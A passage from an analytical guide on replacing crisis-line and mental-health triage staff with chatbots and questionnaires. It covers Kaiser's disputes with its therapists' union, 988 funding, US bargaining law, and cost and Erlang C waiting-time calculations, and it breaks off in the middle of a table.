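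Kaiser's description of e-visits is harder to reconcile with the screenshots. In a December 2025 blog post, it wrote that a health care professional reviews the answers and that the member gets a reply within four hours. The post may describe the usual process for the 30 or so health concerns that e-visits cover, with anxiety and depression as exceptions. Or a professional may review the answers after the referral has appeared. Kaiser could clear this up by publishing how many anxiety and depression questionnaires a clinician reviewed and how many referrals changed as a result.

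Kaiser told KQED that the clerical staff who book appointments on its telephone line are trained to escalate emergencies to clinicians (*‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, 2026). That training would not have helped the patient in the 2025 case, who said nothing that gave the representative a reason to escalate.

Kaiser also says it now consistently meets California's rules on timely access to care. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the time limit depends on the triage decision. If a clerk or a questionnaire wrongly classes an urgent patient as routine, an appointment nine business days later counts as on time.

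### Settlements and investigations

In 2023, Kaiser settled with the Department of Managed Health Care over serious delays in access to mental health care, agreeing to pay a $50 million penalty and invest $150 million over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser accused of violations months after state fine on mental healthcare* (2024). The new telephone system began within months of that settlement.

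In February 2026 Kaiser reached a second settlement, with the US Department of Labor, and agreed to pay more than $28 million to patients who had gone outside its network for mental health care between 2021 and 2024. The department accused Kaiser of having "used patient responses to questionnaires to improperly prevent patients from receiving care". Kaiser told Romeo that the matter did not involve AI. That is quite possible, and most of the period came before the e-visit tool. But the case shows that a simple questionnaire can restrict care badly enough to cost a health plan millions of dollars.

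In February 2025 the state regulator also found that Kaiser had not shown enough oversight to ensure that patients received proper suicide screening, assessment and treatment. NUHW says it sees this "precise violation" in the questionnaire. The finding was about Kaiser's quality assurance in general, but the questionnaire has no suicide question, which makes it an obvious thing to examine next.

The department told CalMatters in July 2026 that it was investigating the new complaint and that the details were confidential. It also said no union had previously complained to it about a health plan's use of algorithms and AI in mental health care. NUHW argues that state law reserves triage for licensed professionals. No public ruling appears to have settled whether the questionnaire counts as triage.

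### What Kaiser's clinicians report

Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician in Walnut Creek, told Romeo that her team had shrunk from nine people to three in just over three years. On a typical day, up to a third of her nearly two dozen calls are with patients who have struggled to get appropriate care. She and a colleague, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, spend more time on what Kaiser staff call "service recovery", regaining the trust of patients the system has let down.

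Melissa Stevens, a psychologist in a chronic-pain programme, said that patients she refers for psychiatric care sometimes never hear back or end up in group classes until she phones a person. Khalsa gave the example of a patient who reports not sleeping and receives an app with sleep advice, when the cause is a manic episode. Neither the PHQ-9 nor the GAD-7 screens for mania.

These accounts are specific and come from several clinics, but they are limited evidence. Clinicians see the patients triage has failed but rarely those it sent to the right place, who have no reason to complain. Several of the people quoted are also active in the dispute, and NUHW helps to fund Capital & Main, which published Romeo's article and disclosed the connection. Romeo does not say what happened to the six clinicians who left Khalsa's team.

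Judging the change requires knowing what happened to the triage clinicians. Kaiser has long blamed delays on a shortage of mental health workers, and therapists who spend all day on triage calls are not treating anyone. If Kaiser moved its triage clinicians into therapy, patients who correctly got a routine appointment may have had a shorter wait. If Kaiser cut the posts, the change replaced clinicians, and the remaining staff took on the extra work of calming people down.

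### Rogers Behavioral Health and Limbic

Kaiser's software is a set of fixed questions. Rogers Behavioral Health, a Wisconsin-based addiction and mental health treatment provider with facilities in 10 states, uses more ambitious software. In late 2024 it announced a partnership with Limbic, which sells AI tools for intake and clinical assessment. Rogers uses an intake chatbot and an AI voice agent, according to a case study Limbic had published by August 2025.

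Limbic's case study credits its system with "real-time routing and prioritization" of patients and presents the project as a success. Staff at Rogers gave Romeo a different account. Erin Quinlan, a behavioural specialist in Madison, described a patient at very severe risk of suicide who needed inpatient care, but whom Rogers admitted to intensive outpatient treatment, the lowest level of care in her building. She estimated that her classes, usually of eight or more people, typically include at least one person who should not be there. Some of these patients have had crises in class and tried to leave the facility.

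Kate Zolandz, a former therapist at another Rogers site, also saw more inappropriate placements after Limbic arrived. She was particularly struck by an apparent lack of screening for past aggression.

Rogers replied that only licensed clinicians make admission, placement and treatment decisions, and that the tool gathers information and gives staff more time with patients. The staff's explanation could still be correct, because a clinician who relies on a chatbot's intake conversation can only consider what came up in it. If the chatbot never asked about a history of violence, the clinician may place the patient wrongly and still be formally responsible for the decision. Oversight by a licensed clinician helps only if the clinician has the time and information to disagree with the software.

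The evidence is weak on both sides. Limbic was describing its own product, and it did not respond to Romeo's requests for comment. Quinlan's estimate has no baseline, and some patients surely ended up in the wrong class before 2024 too. Nobody in Romeo's article cites an independent evaluation. A simple test of the staff's claim would be to compare how many patients Rogers moved to a higher level of care soon after admission, before and after it adopted Limbic. Workers at Rogers' West Allis facility voted 54 to 4 in April 2026 to join NUHW, but by August Rogers had not agreed to meet them.

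### The Northern California contract

Kaiser's contract with its Northern California mental health staff expired on 30 September 2025. On 18 March 2026 about 2,400 of them held a one-day strike, joined by more than 23,000 nurses, according to AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns*. Kaiser denied the union's claim that it was replacing therapists with AI.

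The argument centred on a sentence in Kaiser's 2025 contract with its Southern California therapists, which states that the intention of new technologies, including AI, "is not to replace but to assist" them. NUHW's *2400 Kaiser mental health therapists to strike on Wednesday March 18* (2026) reports that Kaiser would not agree to the same wording in Northern California. When negotiators asked whether this foreshadowed layoffs, Kaiser's officials said they wanted "flexibility". Marcucci-Morris, who sits on the bargaining committee, told KQED that management denied any intention to replace therapists but would not put the denial in the contract.

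The clause is weaker than the dispute over it suggests. It states an intention and does not prohibit anything, so Kaiser could probably cut posts and attribute the cuts to a reorganisation. It also covers only technology, so it might not have applied to Kaiser's telephone change in January 2024, which replaced clinicians with clerks.

Two other proposals from Kaiser may therefore matter more. One would make it easier to lay off clinicians and refer patients to outside companies. The other would give Kaiser "sole discretion" to set or change how its mental health care operates, according to NUHW's *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution Opposing* (2026). If the union won the AI sentence but conceded the discretion clause, it would have little say over the next change to triage.

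Kaiser's offer included a 17.5% pay rise over the contract and a joint committee on AI. Kaiser Permanente (2026) told employees in June that the committee of managers, clinicians and union representatives would give "input and recommendations". Kaiser said that after 34 bargaining sessions NUHW had rejected the idea without discussing its substance. The two sides agreed to mediation.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, held a hearing on the dispute on 21 July, which Kaiser declined to attend. The city and other public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums last year for more than 39,000 employees and retirees, so the supervisors were partly acting as customers. On 1 September all 11 voted for a resolution urging Kaiser to withdraw the three demands. The resolution does not bind Kaiser, but a large customer, unlike most patients, can take its business elsewhere.

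Four days of mediation in August produced no progress, and as of 1 September no further sessions were planned. Union members had authorised a three-day strike but had not set a date. The two sides appear not to have reached an agreement by early December 2026, which would mean the clinicians had been without a contract for over 14 months.

### The agreement with the Alliance

Kaiser has reached an agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 other Kaiser employees, including nurses and technicians. Negotiators settled the text of an article on AI in August 2025, and the Alliance's members had ratified 52 new contracts by April 2026.

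Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, describe how it came about. The researchers, two of them at the MIT Sloan School of Management, observed a joint subgroup that spent more than 150 hours on the subject. The members discussed what each side needed instead of trading demands. They disagreed mainly over when workers should become involved. The unions wanted a say from the moment someone defined the problem that technology might solve. Managers worried about confidentiality and about how to do this when many parts of Kaiser make their own technology decisions.

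The agreement created a national task force, with five members from each side, that shares information about planned technology, hears concerns and makes recommendations. Below it, more than 3,500 existing teams of frontline workers and managers will receive training to suggest uses for AI. A preamble states that technology should "complement clinical judgment and professional practice" and commits Kaiser to involving employees throughout a tool's life, including its evaluation.

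Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, a word Kaiser repeated to its therapists in *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026). They are well informed but not entirely detached, because Kochan has studied Kaiser's partnership with its unions since 1997 and presented the framework for worker involvement to both sides before the talks. They also stress that much of the work lies ahead and that the task force needs to include the managers who decide on technology spending.

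The task force can make recommendations but, according to the researchers' summary, has no veto. The Alliance accepted that after 29 years of formal partnership with Kaiser, in which its members had seen joint committees get results. NUHW refused something similar. In its recent experience, Kaiser had changed triage first and then, by the union's account, ignored its requests for information for 18 months. An advisory committee is much less useful to a union that expects management to ignore its advice, particularly if the same contract gives management sole discretion.

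### When an employer must bargain over automation

US law imposes no general duty to bargain over automation. Under the National Labor Relations Act, a private employer whose staff have chosen a union must bargain over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, known as mandatory subjects, and must reach agreement or a genuine deadlock before changing them. It may refuse to bargain over other subjects. Kochan and colleagues note that the Alliance and Kaiser have a history of voluntarily negotiating beyond the mandatory subjects.

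Whether a decision to automate is a mandatory subject of bargaining depends largely on what happens to the work. In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees, who did the same jobs in the same plant. The Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained first. It wanted to save on labour costs, which a union can address in bargaining. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company gave up an unprofitable contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of the decision, such as severance pay and transfers, but not over the decision itself. In a footnote, the justices left the question of automation to be decided on the facts of each case.

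An employer that keeps a service running but gives the work to software or cheaper staff looks more like the manufacturer, while one that closes the service looks more like the cleaning company. NEDA could have argued that it was like the cleaning company, and its union could have answered that NEDA had announced Tessa at the same time. The charges in the NEDA case were withdrawn, so the point was left undecided.

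NUHW has filed a charge with the NLRB over Kaiser's telephone system. Clerks now answer calls that the union's members used to answer, a change that resembles the one in *Fibreboard*. Kaiser might reply that the clerks only schedule appointments and clinicians still do the clinical work. An employer must also give a union the information it needs to bargain, so the union's unanswered requests for information could matter even if Kaiser wins on the main point.

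A union can waive its right to bargain over a subject in its contract, and the NLRB has changed its standard more than once for how explicit the wording must be. Kaiser could argue that a clause granting it sole discretion over models of care is such a waiver. If a contract expires without a replacement, the employer must generally keep existing working conditions in place while it bargains.

Even a union with a good case may wait years for a ruling. The NLRB can order an employer to bargain, restore the earlier arrangement and pay lost wages, but it can't impose fines. The Act doesn't require employers to bargain with staff who have no union, and volunteers generally don't count as employees. It also doesn't cover state and local government employers, whose duties depend on state law.

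## Testing the reasons given for replacing staff

Organisations usually give more than one reason for replacing staff with a chatbot. NEDA's managers cited legal duties, insurance costs and long waits, and Kaiser has long blamed delays on a shortage of clinicians. Such problems are usually real, but a board still has to find out how serious they are at its own service and whether a chatbot would solve them better than more staff, better pay or a partnership with another line.

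A useful question for managers is whether they would still remove the posts if the problem they cite disappeared next month. If so, they have some other reason, such as avoiding a union or pleasing a donor who likes technology. That hidden motive does not make a chatbot dangerous, but managers who wanted the posts gone are unlikely to restore them if the chatbot fails.

### Rising demand

Demand for 988 has more than doubled since the three-digit number launched. KFF counted 277,407 contacts in June 2022 and more than 600,000 a month over the past year, with many months since late 2025 near or above 700,000. KFF puts the annual rise to March 2026 at 15%. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) gives 11.5%, comparing the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. If a service growing this fast can't hire quickly enough, people will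 have to wait, whereas a chatbot can hold many conversations at once.

Growth in calls alone is a poor reason to replace counsellors, because 988's counsellors answered most of the additional calls. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit for Congress, reports that monthly calls rose 87% between July 2022 and September 2025, while the share that counsellors answered rose from about 83% to about 90%. By then, SAMHSA had awarded states and territories about $506 million to build local capacity. Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026), a one-page report card, shows the state's in-state answer rate rising from 68% in July 2022 to 93% in June 2026.

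Texts and chats have gone less well. In the worst months, counsellors answered about 82% of texts and 70% of chats, and texters waited more than 12 minutes on average for an answer. The average text conversation lasts 53 minutes, compared with 14 for a phone call, although some counsellors handle more than one text conversation at a time.

South Korea's 109 line does much worse, missing more than half of its calls. It is adding counsellors, and if each answers as many calls as the current ones do, the line will answer about 1,030 a day, or 92% of current demand, not counting any time saved by its report-writing software.

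The record to request is a monthly table of contacts received, answered and abandoned, split by channel and going back about three years. Managers should define every column, because officials in seven of the 11 states GAO interviewed said their own figures differed from the network's. The table can also count the same person many times. Officials in one state told GAO that a few individuals call hundreds of times a week, and callers who get no answer presumably redial.

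An organisation may be partly responsible for a surge in contacts. Officials in all 11 states said that advertising had increased contacts. Advertising a crisis line is worthwhile, but managers who do it while leaving counselling posts empty have helped to create the queue they are complaining about.

### Callers sent by chatbots

Some new demand for crisis lines comes from AI chatbots. In October 2026 the Irish messaging service spunout.ie reported that chatbots were referring more young people to it, "at a higher rate of distress" (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). The service said these young people take longer to calm down, and that it brings in the emergency services when it cannot calm them.

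Greater distress among texters referred by chatbots does not establish that the chatbots made anyone worse. A chatbot may suggest a helpline only when somebody mentions suicide, so the people it refers would be more distressed than other texters even if it had helped them. Or some of them may have confided in a chatbot for weeks and reached a human late. This is one service's account, but such delays are plausible enough that other lines should start recording who referred each person.

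When conversations get longer, a count of contacts understates the work. This also happens when a service gives its simple contacts to a chatbot. Suppose 60 of a line's 100 contacts take 10 minutes each and the other 40 take 40 minutes each. A chatbot that handles all the short ones removes 60% of the contacts but only 27% of the counselling time. A manager who cut staff in proportion to contacts would leave the remaining counsellors with far more work than they could do.

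### Short and unstable funding

Crisis lines depend on funding that others can withdraw. Congress provided $535 million for 988 in fiscal 2026, according to *Kennedy Confirms Administration Plans To Reinstate 988 Line For LGBTQ+ Youth*, a news summary from that April, and the request for 2027 is the same amount. If contacts keep growing by 11.5% a year, the same funding would provide about a tenth less federal money per contact. SAMHSA's main grants to states for local centres were also due to end on 29 September 2026. It planned a new round, but in March only about half the states had their own funding in place. Officials in one state told GAO that without federal money they would have to shorten their centre's hours and phase out texts and chats.

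A cheap chatbot could keep some service running in such a state. To test the claim, a board needs the last few years' accounts, the current budget, the reserves, and the grant letters with their end dates and restrictions. It also needs the chatbot's price after any free period, including the cost of the staff who will supervise it. NEDA paid nothing for Tessa, but the arrangement did not include anyone to read the transcripts.

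A foundation may restrict its grant to technology and refuse to pay salaries, so a charity can have money for a chatbot while it is short of counsellors. That is a real constraint, but the board should know that it is buying what the funder wants to pay for. Another warning sign is a shortfall that nobody has asked donors or other funders to fill.

### How 988 lost and regained its LGBTQ+ option

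A funding decision can remove capacity quickly, as happened with 988's option for LGBTQ+ young people. From September 2022 they could reach counsellors with specialised training by pressing 3 on the phone, or by text or chat. Contacts grew from 1,752 in the first month to 69,571 in June 2025, when they made up about 8% of all 988 contacts. That month the Trump administration ordered the service to end within 30 days, and it closed on 17 July.

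SAMHSA said the money had run out. Federal officials also said that 988 would "no longer silo" its services, according to ABC News' *988's LGBTQ+ hotline to relaunch* (2026). This is a policy reason that would have applied however much money was left. Use was still increasing when the service ended, according to KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line Under Pressure* (2026), so falling demand was not the cause.

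The Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention charity for LGBTQ+ young people, had handled about half of the contacts. Nearly 250 of its counsellors and support staff did this work, according to its *Trump Administration Orders Termination of National LGBTQ Youth Suicide Lifeline*. The charity had spent several years winning the funding, building the operation and training those people, and then had a month to dismantle it all. It kept its separate lifeline open but said its capacity had halved. An emergency appeal later raised more than $20.4 million from about 26,000 people, according to the charity's *The Trump Administration Shut Down the Federal Suicide Prevention Lifeline*.

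After the option closed, young people who had used it could still contact the general 988 service. Answer rates for texts and chats across the network were low from June to September 2025, which SAMHSA officials attributed to more texts and longer conversations. The low rates began before the closure, so it cannot fully explain them, but sending tens of thousands more contacts a month to general counsellors is unlikely to have helped.

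Congress set aside $33.1 million for 988's LGBTQIA+ option in the fiscal 2026 budget. In March 2026 SAMHSA officials told GAO that they were still working through the requirements, and the option did not return until 30 September, according to *Lines for Life Welcomes the Return of LGBTQIA+ 988 Option 3* (Witting, 2026). Awarding contracts takes time, but a lack of money cannot explain the last six months of the delay. The most useful test of a financial reason is whether the decision changes when the money comes back.

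The restored service also has about a third less funding than the one that closed, which received up to $50 million. Vibrant, which runs the network, accepted applications only from centres active in it. The Trevor Project was inactive because the government had cancelled its service, and The Advocate's *Trump admin rejects The Trevor Project from restored LGBTQ+ 988 crisis lifeline* (2026) confirmed its exclusion in August. Other centres must now cover the roughly half of the old volume that The Trevor Project used to handle.

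Dismissed counsellors find other jobs, and training their successors takes months, so a board that plans to cut counsellors to get through a bad year should include the cost of rebuilding the team. A temporary chatbot may become permanent simply because no counsellors are left to take the work back.

### Turnover and burnout

The best figures on staffing come from *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Holliday and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 centres. It found that 71% of the leaders who answered the question considered their centre understaffed. Recruiting was difficult for 81% and keeping staff for 79%. The paper also cites a study in which 18% of crisis-line volunteers reported moderate to high distress. Software that relieved some of this strain, or covered shifts nobody will work, would be welcome.

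Leaders of underfunded services have an incentive to report shortages, but only 9% found it very difficult to staff adequately for their volume of contacts. The most common difficulty, reported by 89%, was finding the money to hire. If a service has applicants but can't afford to pay them, its board should treat the shortage as a funding problem.

Crisis lines have other ways to deal with staff shortages. Recruitment was a problem at 66% of the centres that used volunteers, against 86% of those with only paid staff, and at 76% of centres that allowed remote work, against 89% of those that did not. The survey cannot establish that volunteers or remote work caused the difference, but both are inexpensive to try. The Veterans Crisis Line, which the Department of Veterans Affairs runs with its own staff, lost 18% of its responders in fiscal 2025. It still had 1,149 employees in April 2026 and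 answered between 89% and 99% of contacts each month of that fiscal year, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026). A service can evidently keep operating despite considerable turnover if it has the money to keep hiring.

Managers who blame turnover should be able to show how many people left each quarter and why, how long each vacancy stayed open, how many people applied, and how the pay compares with similar local jobs. Their case is weaker if they froze vacancies or never advertised them, or if departures began only after the chatbot was announced. The board should also ask what the remaining counsellors will do all day, because a shift made up entirely of the hardest conversations may burn them out faster.

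### Legal liability for volunteers

Volunteers hear about child abuse, violence and suicide attempts. A charity that mishandles such a disclosure may be sued or breach a legal duty to report it, and its insurer may raise the premium or refuse cover. NEDA's managers cited a version of this risk as a reason for replacing staff, and it can be a sound reason for a small charity. It is the hardest reason for outsiders to check because the evidence is in private correspondence.

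The board itself should get and read several years of the insurer's renewal letters, a quote from at least one other insurer, a list of past claims, and written legal advice on reporting duties. It should also check the dates, because a premium that jumped before anyone discussed a chatbot supports the managers' account much more than a legal opinion they commissioned after the decision.

Crisis lines can use volunteers despite the liability. Of the centres that Matthews and colleagues surveyed, 41 used volunteers, on a line where every conversation may involve suicide. Replacing volunteers with a chatbot doesn't end disclosures either, since a child can tell a chatbot about abuse too. The most informative document is therefore the insurer's quote for covering the chatbot. If nobody has asked for one, liability was probably not the reason for the decision.

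### Round-the-clock cover

Staffing a single seat day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time posts, not counting cover for illness and holidays. Many charities will never be able to afford that, though people in distress need help at all hours. Even within 988, some states do not provide local text and chat services around the clock and rely on national backup centres the rest of the time. In the worst month, people whose texts went to those centres waited more than 21 minutes on average.

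Gaps in service usually occur at particular hours, so a board should ask for the number of contacts and the answer rate for each hour and day, alongside the staff rota. If the line fails people between midnight and 8 a.m., the proposal should cover only those hours, because removing the day shift as well would serve some other purpose.

Small lines outside the 988 network could also share night cover with a system like the network's, in which calls generally pass to backup centres after two minutes, and texts and chats after five. They could hire people to work nights from home, as 60% of the surveyed centres already allow some remote work.

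### What "scaling" counts

Proposals often promise to "scale" a service, meaning to reach many more people without hiring many more staff. Neville writes that suppliers market AI to overwhelmed helplines as a "silver bullet to help with scale and speed". Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How AI Can Strengthen Human Connection, Not Replace It* (2026) calls AI coaches that offer "guidance at scale" promising in a sector where demand often exceeds capacity, but warns that automation can feel at odds with care. The argument for scaling this way is that once a chatbot is running, each extra conversation costs almost nothing, and that it may reach people too embarrassed to phone.

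The difficulty is in what the larger number refers to, which is usually conversations started.

| Figure in the proposal | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations started | Every time someone opens the chat | People who left after a message or two; repeat visits by the same person |
| Messages exchanged | All the text on both sides | Whether the chatbot understood; confusion makes this number go up |
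| Answer rate and waiting time | How many people got a first reply, and how fast | Whether the reply was any use |
| Share of users who found it helpful | People who stayed long enough to give a rating | People who gave up before the rating |

SAMHSA judges 988's capacity mainly by contact volume, answer rate and average time to answer. These are reasonable measures of a human service, because a trained counsellor who answers will normally go on to do the rest of the job. A chatbot gets nearly perfect scores on answer rate and time to answer simply because it replies immediately. People still give up during the conversation, as one of Tessa's users did when its crisis module got stuck in a loop, but reports on waiting times don't include them.

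Suppose 1,000 people contact a helpline, and its counsellors answer 500 and give 400 of them the help they came for. A chatbot that replied to all 1,000 and helped 300 would double the service's reach but help 100 fewer people. To detect this, a board needs to know how many people got the help they came for, how many left partway and at what point, and how many of those the chatbot passed to a human reached one.

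A large volume of conversations can also be worth money. Crisis Text Line shared anonymised conversation data with a for-profit spin-off, Loris.ai, which was to build customer-service software and share the profits with the charity. The charity ended the arrangement in 2022 after a public backlash. No one has suggested that the arrangement affected its staffing, and it still keeps a human counsellor in every conversation. But when a supplier offers a chatbot cheaply, the board should find out who may use the transcripts and for what.

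### When the alternative is no answer

The best argument for a chatbot is that it could help people whose calls go unanswered. In September 2025, 988 received 460,264 calls and counsellors answered about 90% of them, leaving roughly 46,000 unanswered. South Korea's line misses more calls than it answers. A counsellor would do better than a chatbot, but none is available to these callers, so refusing to provide a chatbot that helps even a little leaves them worse off.

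The argument depends on the person getting no help without the chatbot. Some of those 46,000 callers will have changed their minds, and others will have called back and got through. A small helpline that cannot answer can also send callers to 988 or another staffed line, where they could talk to a person instead of a chatbot. The argument is strongest where no such line exists or where that line is also overloaded.

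A staff shortage also justifies using a chatbot only for contacts that staff would have missed. It can justify a chatbot that picks up after ten minutes of waiting while the same number of counsellors keep working, but not one that replaces those counsellors, because the organisation would then be causing the shortage it uses as an excuse. Alabama's figures also suggest that the shortage may not be permanent.

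A chatbot that answers when no counsellor is free has to be better than no answer, and for someone in danger that mostly means getting them to a human. Nix (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that recent research found chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. A crisis line's chatbot can have a better way to pass people to a human than a general-purpose product does. But an overflow chatbot operates when every counsellor is busy, so the person it passes on may rejoin the queue they have just left. Unless the service keeps somebody free for these cases, the chatbot will fail the people in most danger.

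Finally, the chatbot must not drive away people who would otherwise have waited or called back. Neville cites an Australian survey of the public and users of the crisis service Lifeline, in which about half said they would be less inclined to contact the service if they learned it used automation. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a generative chatbot, and people may not act in a crisis as they say they would. A service could get better evidence by recording how many callers hang up when a chatbot answers, and how many of them try again.

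## Calculating cost and waiting time

People who propose replacing counsellors with chatbots usually claim that a chatbot conversation costs a fraction of a human one and that people will wait less. Both claims may be true for the contacts the chatbot takes over but not for the service as a whole. A board can check them with a calculator if managers can tell it how many contacts arrive each hour and how long counsellors spend on them.

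### What a human contact costs

The most detailed published figures date from the planning of 988. Vibrant Emotional Health (2021), which runs the network, forecast that local centres would spend $441 million in the first year, or $79 per contact. SAMHSA's *988 Appropriations Report* (2021), published seven months later, put the cost per contact at $82.

Vibrant's forecast assumes a well-staffed service in which counsellors answer 85% of contacts within 20 seconds, spend 20 minutes on each, and earn the average pay of a social worker. It also assumes they get 105 hours of initial training, then 15 hours a month of coaching, debriefing and refresher courses. The forecast covers supervisors, managers, rent and equipment, but not the backup centres and shared telephone and data systems, for which SAMHSA expected to need about $110 million a year.

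Actual spending is harder to determine because several funders share it. GAO's *Behavioral Health* (2026) reports that recipients of six federal awards for 988 had spent about $906 million by July 2025. That is roughly $50 for each contact up to then, including start-up costs but excluding state and private money. The New Zealand charity Lifeline, on its *What We Do* page, puts the cost of answering a call at about 36 dollars, presumably in local currency, but doesn't say what this includes.

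The average cost per contact is a poor guide to what a chatbot would save, because contacts vary widely in length. Vibrant's forecast works out to about $4 a minute. At that rate, a 14-minute phone call, the average for 988 in September 2025, costs about $55, and a 53-minute text conversation costs over $200, or less if the counsellor handles several at once. GAO's monthly volumes and average lengths imply that texts made up 18% of contacts that month but about 41% of conversation time, nearly as much as phone calls. A chatbot that took only short phone calls would therefore save much less than the average suggests.

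### Whether crisis lines save money

Some economists have studied whether crisis lines pay for themselves. *The Benefits of Investment in Crisis Support Services* (2026), by LifeLine International, a federation of crisis lines, collects the favourable results. The best known is from Belgium, where researchers estimated that a telephone and chat service would prevent about 36% of suicides and first attempts over ten years. They estimated that spending €218,899 on the service would save the public health system €1,452,022, or 6.6 times as much, with most of the saving coming from the telephone service.

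There is little other formal evidence. In *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions*, Ryen and Vimefall (2025) found 16 evaluations published between 2000 and 2023, and only the Belgian one was about a helpline. They describe its result as cost-saving with small health benefits. The Belgian researchers took the size of the effect from an earlier study, as is common in this field. Suicide is rare enough that even a large study may include too few deaths to show whether a service prevents them.

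*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) compares American states by how many calls their crisis centres were missing before the 988 line launched. States that had missed more calls improved their answer rates more, but their suicide deaths did not fall detectably more, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions. However, calls that a state's own centres missed could still go to a national backup centre, so the study mainly tests the value of better local capacity, which is a smaller change than going from no answer to an answer.

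None of these studies compared a helpline with a chatbot, so the 6.6 figure isn't evidence of what replacement would do. The Belgian numbers do allow a rough break-even calculation. If a free chatbot replaced the whole service, the funder would save €218,899, which is 15% of the estimated benefit. Society would therefore lose money if the chatbot achieved less than 85% of what the counsellors did. The health system would bear that loss, while the saving would appear in the charity's accounts.

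LifeLine International also cites a study of an Australian online crisis service, which valued the social return on an investment of AU$860,517 at AU$7.642 million. It gives the return as AU$8.40 per dollar, although its figures work out at AU$8.88. The study found that most of the benefit came from users at less immediate risk, who got help before they reached a crisis. A manager might well classify these users' contacts as simple and give them to a chatbot.

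### What a chatbot budget leaves out

A hypothetical crisis line receives eight contacts an hour, day and night, and its counsellors spend an average of 30 minutes on each. Its managers propose using a chatbot for the simple contacts, which make up a quarter of the total and take a counsellor 12 minutes on average.

The chatbot would take 17,520 contacts a year, which use 3,504 hours of counselling time. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 8,760 hours, so the chatbot would free two-fifths of a seat. Rent and managers' salaries would stay the same, so the line would save money only if it removed a post or no longer had to hire someone. A saving of $1.4 million, calculated by multiplying the contacts by Vibrant's $79 each, therefore can't be assumed.

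Proposals usually state only the supplier's price clearly. The other costs are easy to miss because they are staff time or arise only if something goes wrong.

| Cost | What it pays for | Size in the invented service |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical supervision | A clinician who approves the chatbot's content and checks every change the supplier makes | About 200 hours a year, at half a day a week |
| Escalation staff | A counsellor kept free for people the chatbot passes on | 8,760 hours a year for one seat |
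| Monitoring | Staff who read transcripts | 1,460 hours a year at five minutes for every conversation, or 146 for one in ten |
| Insurance | Cover for harm the chatbot causes | The insurer's written quote |
| Incidents | Investigation, legal advice, and counsellors to take the chatbot's contacts while it is off | 9.6 hours of counselling for each day off, plus professional fees |
| Reopening | Recruiting and training a new team if the chatbot fails | 105 hours of initial training per counsellor, on Vibrant's assumption |

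Whether the plan saves anything depends on how the line handles conversations the chatbot escalates. Keeping one counsellor available for them around the clock takes two and a half times as many hours as the chatbot frees. The line could give that counsellor work that is easy to interrupt, such as reading transcripts, or pay a larger line to take escalations.

If the line replaces all its counsellors with chatbots, the largest cost is reopening the human service. Staffing five seats around the clock takes about 21 full-time counsellors, before allowing for holidays. Training a new team that size would take about 2,200 paid hours, excluding the time of the trainers, who would also have left.

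Supervised tools can still be worthwhile. In *From Waitlists to Well-Being*, Cai, Likvornik and Zychlinski modelled AI support for people waiting to start therapy, including fixed set-up costs and continuing supervision. In a case study based on a US veterans' mental health unit, the support substantially reduced the number of extra therapists the unit would need to recruit. However, clinicians in that model audit samples of past conversations, and one supervisor can look after many patients because the audits don't have to happen immediately. That can work for people waiting weeks for therapy, but someone in immediate danger on a crisis line can't wait for the next audit.

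### The standard queue formula

Cutting staff time by 10% can make waits several times longer. The effect can be calculated with a formula that the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out for telephone exchanges in 1917, now known to call-centre managers as Erlang C. Vibrant's contractor used a tool of this kind for the $79 forecast.

The formula assumes that contacts arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that their lengths vary randomly around an average, and that each counsellor takes one contact at a time, in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody gives up while waiting.

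The inputs are λ, the number of contacts per hour; h, the average handling time in hours, including notes; and n, the number of counsellors on duty. The first step is to multiply λ by h to get the workload, a, which is the average number of counsellors who will be busy. If a is equal to or greater than n, the queue keeps growing and no average exists. Otherwise, the probability P that a new contact has to wait is:

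P = X ÷ (S + X)

where X = (aⁿ ÷ n!) × n ÷ (n − a)

and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!

S represents the states in which at least one counsellor is free, and X those in which all are busy. The mean wait, averaged over everyone including those who get straight through, is then:

W = P × h ÷ (n − a)

In the invented service, eight contacts an hour at half an hour each give a workload of 4. With five counsellors, X is about 42.7 and S about 34.3, so P is 42.7 ÷ 77, or 55.4%. The mean wait is 0.554 × 30 ÷ 1, or 16.6 minutes.

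The important part is n − a, the spare capacity, which here is one counsellor. Several people often arrive close together by chance, and only the spare capacity can clear the queue they form. Hiring a sixth counsellor raises the number of staff by 20% but doubles the spare capacity, and the mean wait falls to 4.3 minutes.

### Five counsellors or four

The table applies the formula to the managers' proposal. The last column uses a related formula, Erlang A, which allows for people who hang up. It assumes that people are willing to wait ten minutes on average. Staff at the Dutch suicide-prevention line 113 estimated about the same for people waiting to chat, according to de Boer, Mérelle and colleagues in *A Call Center Model for Online Mental Health Support*.

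| Situation | Contacts an hour for counsellors | Minutes each | Counsellors | Mean wait if nobody hangs up | Share who hang up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 | 30 | 5 | 16.6 minutes | 14% |
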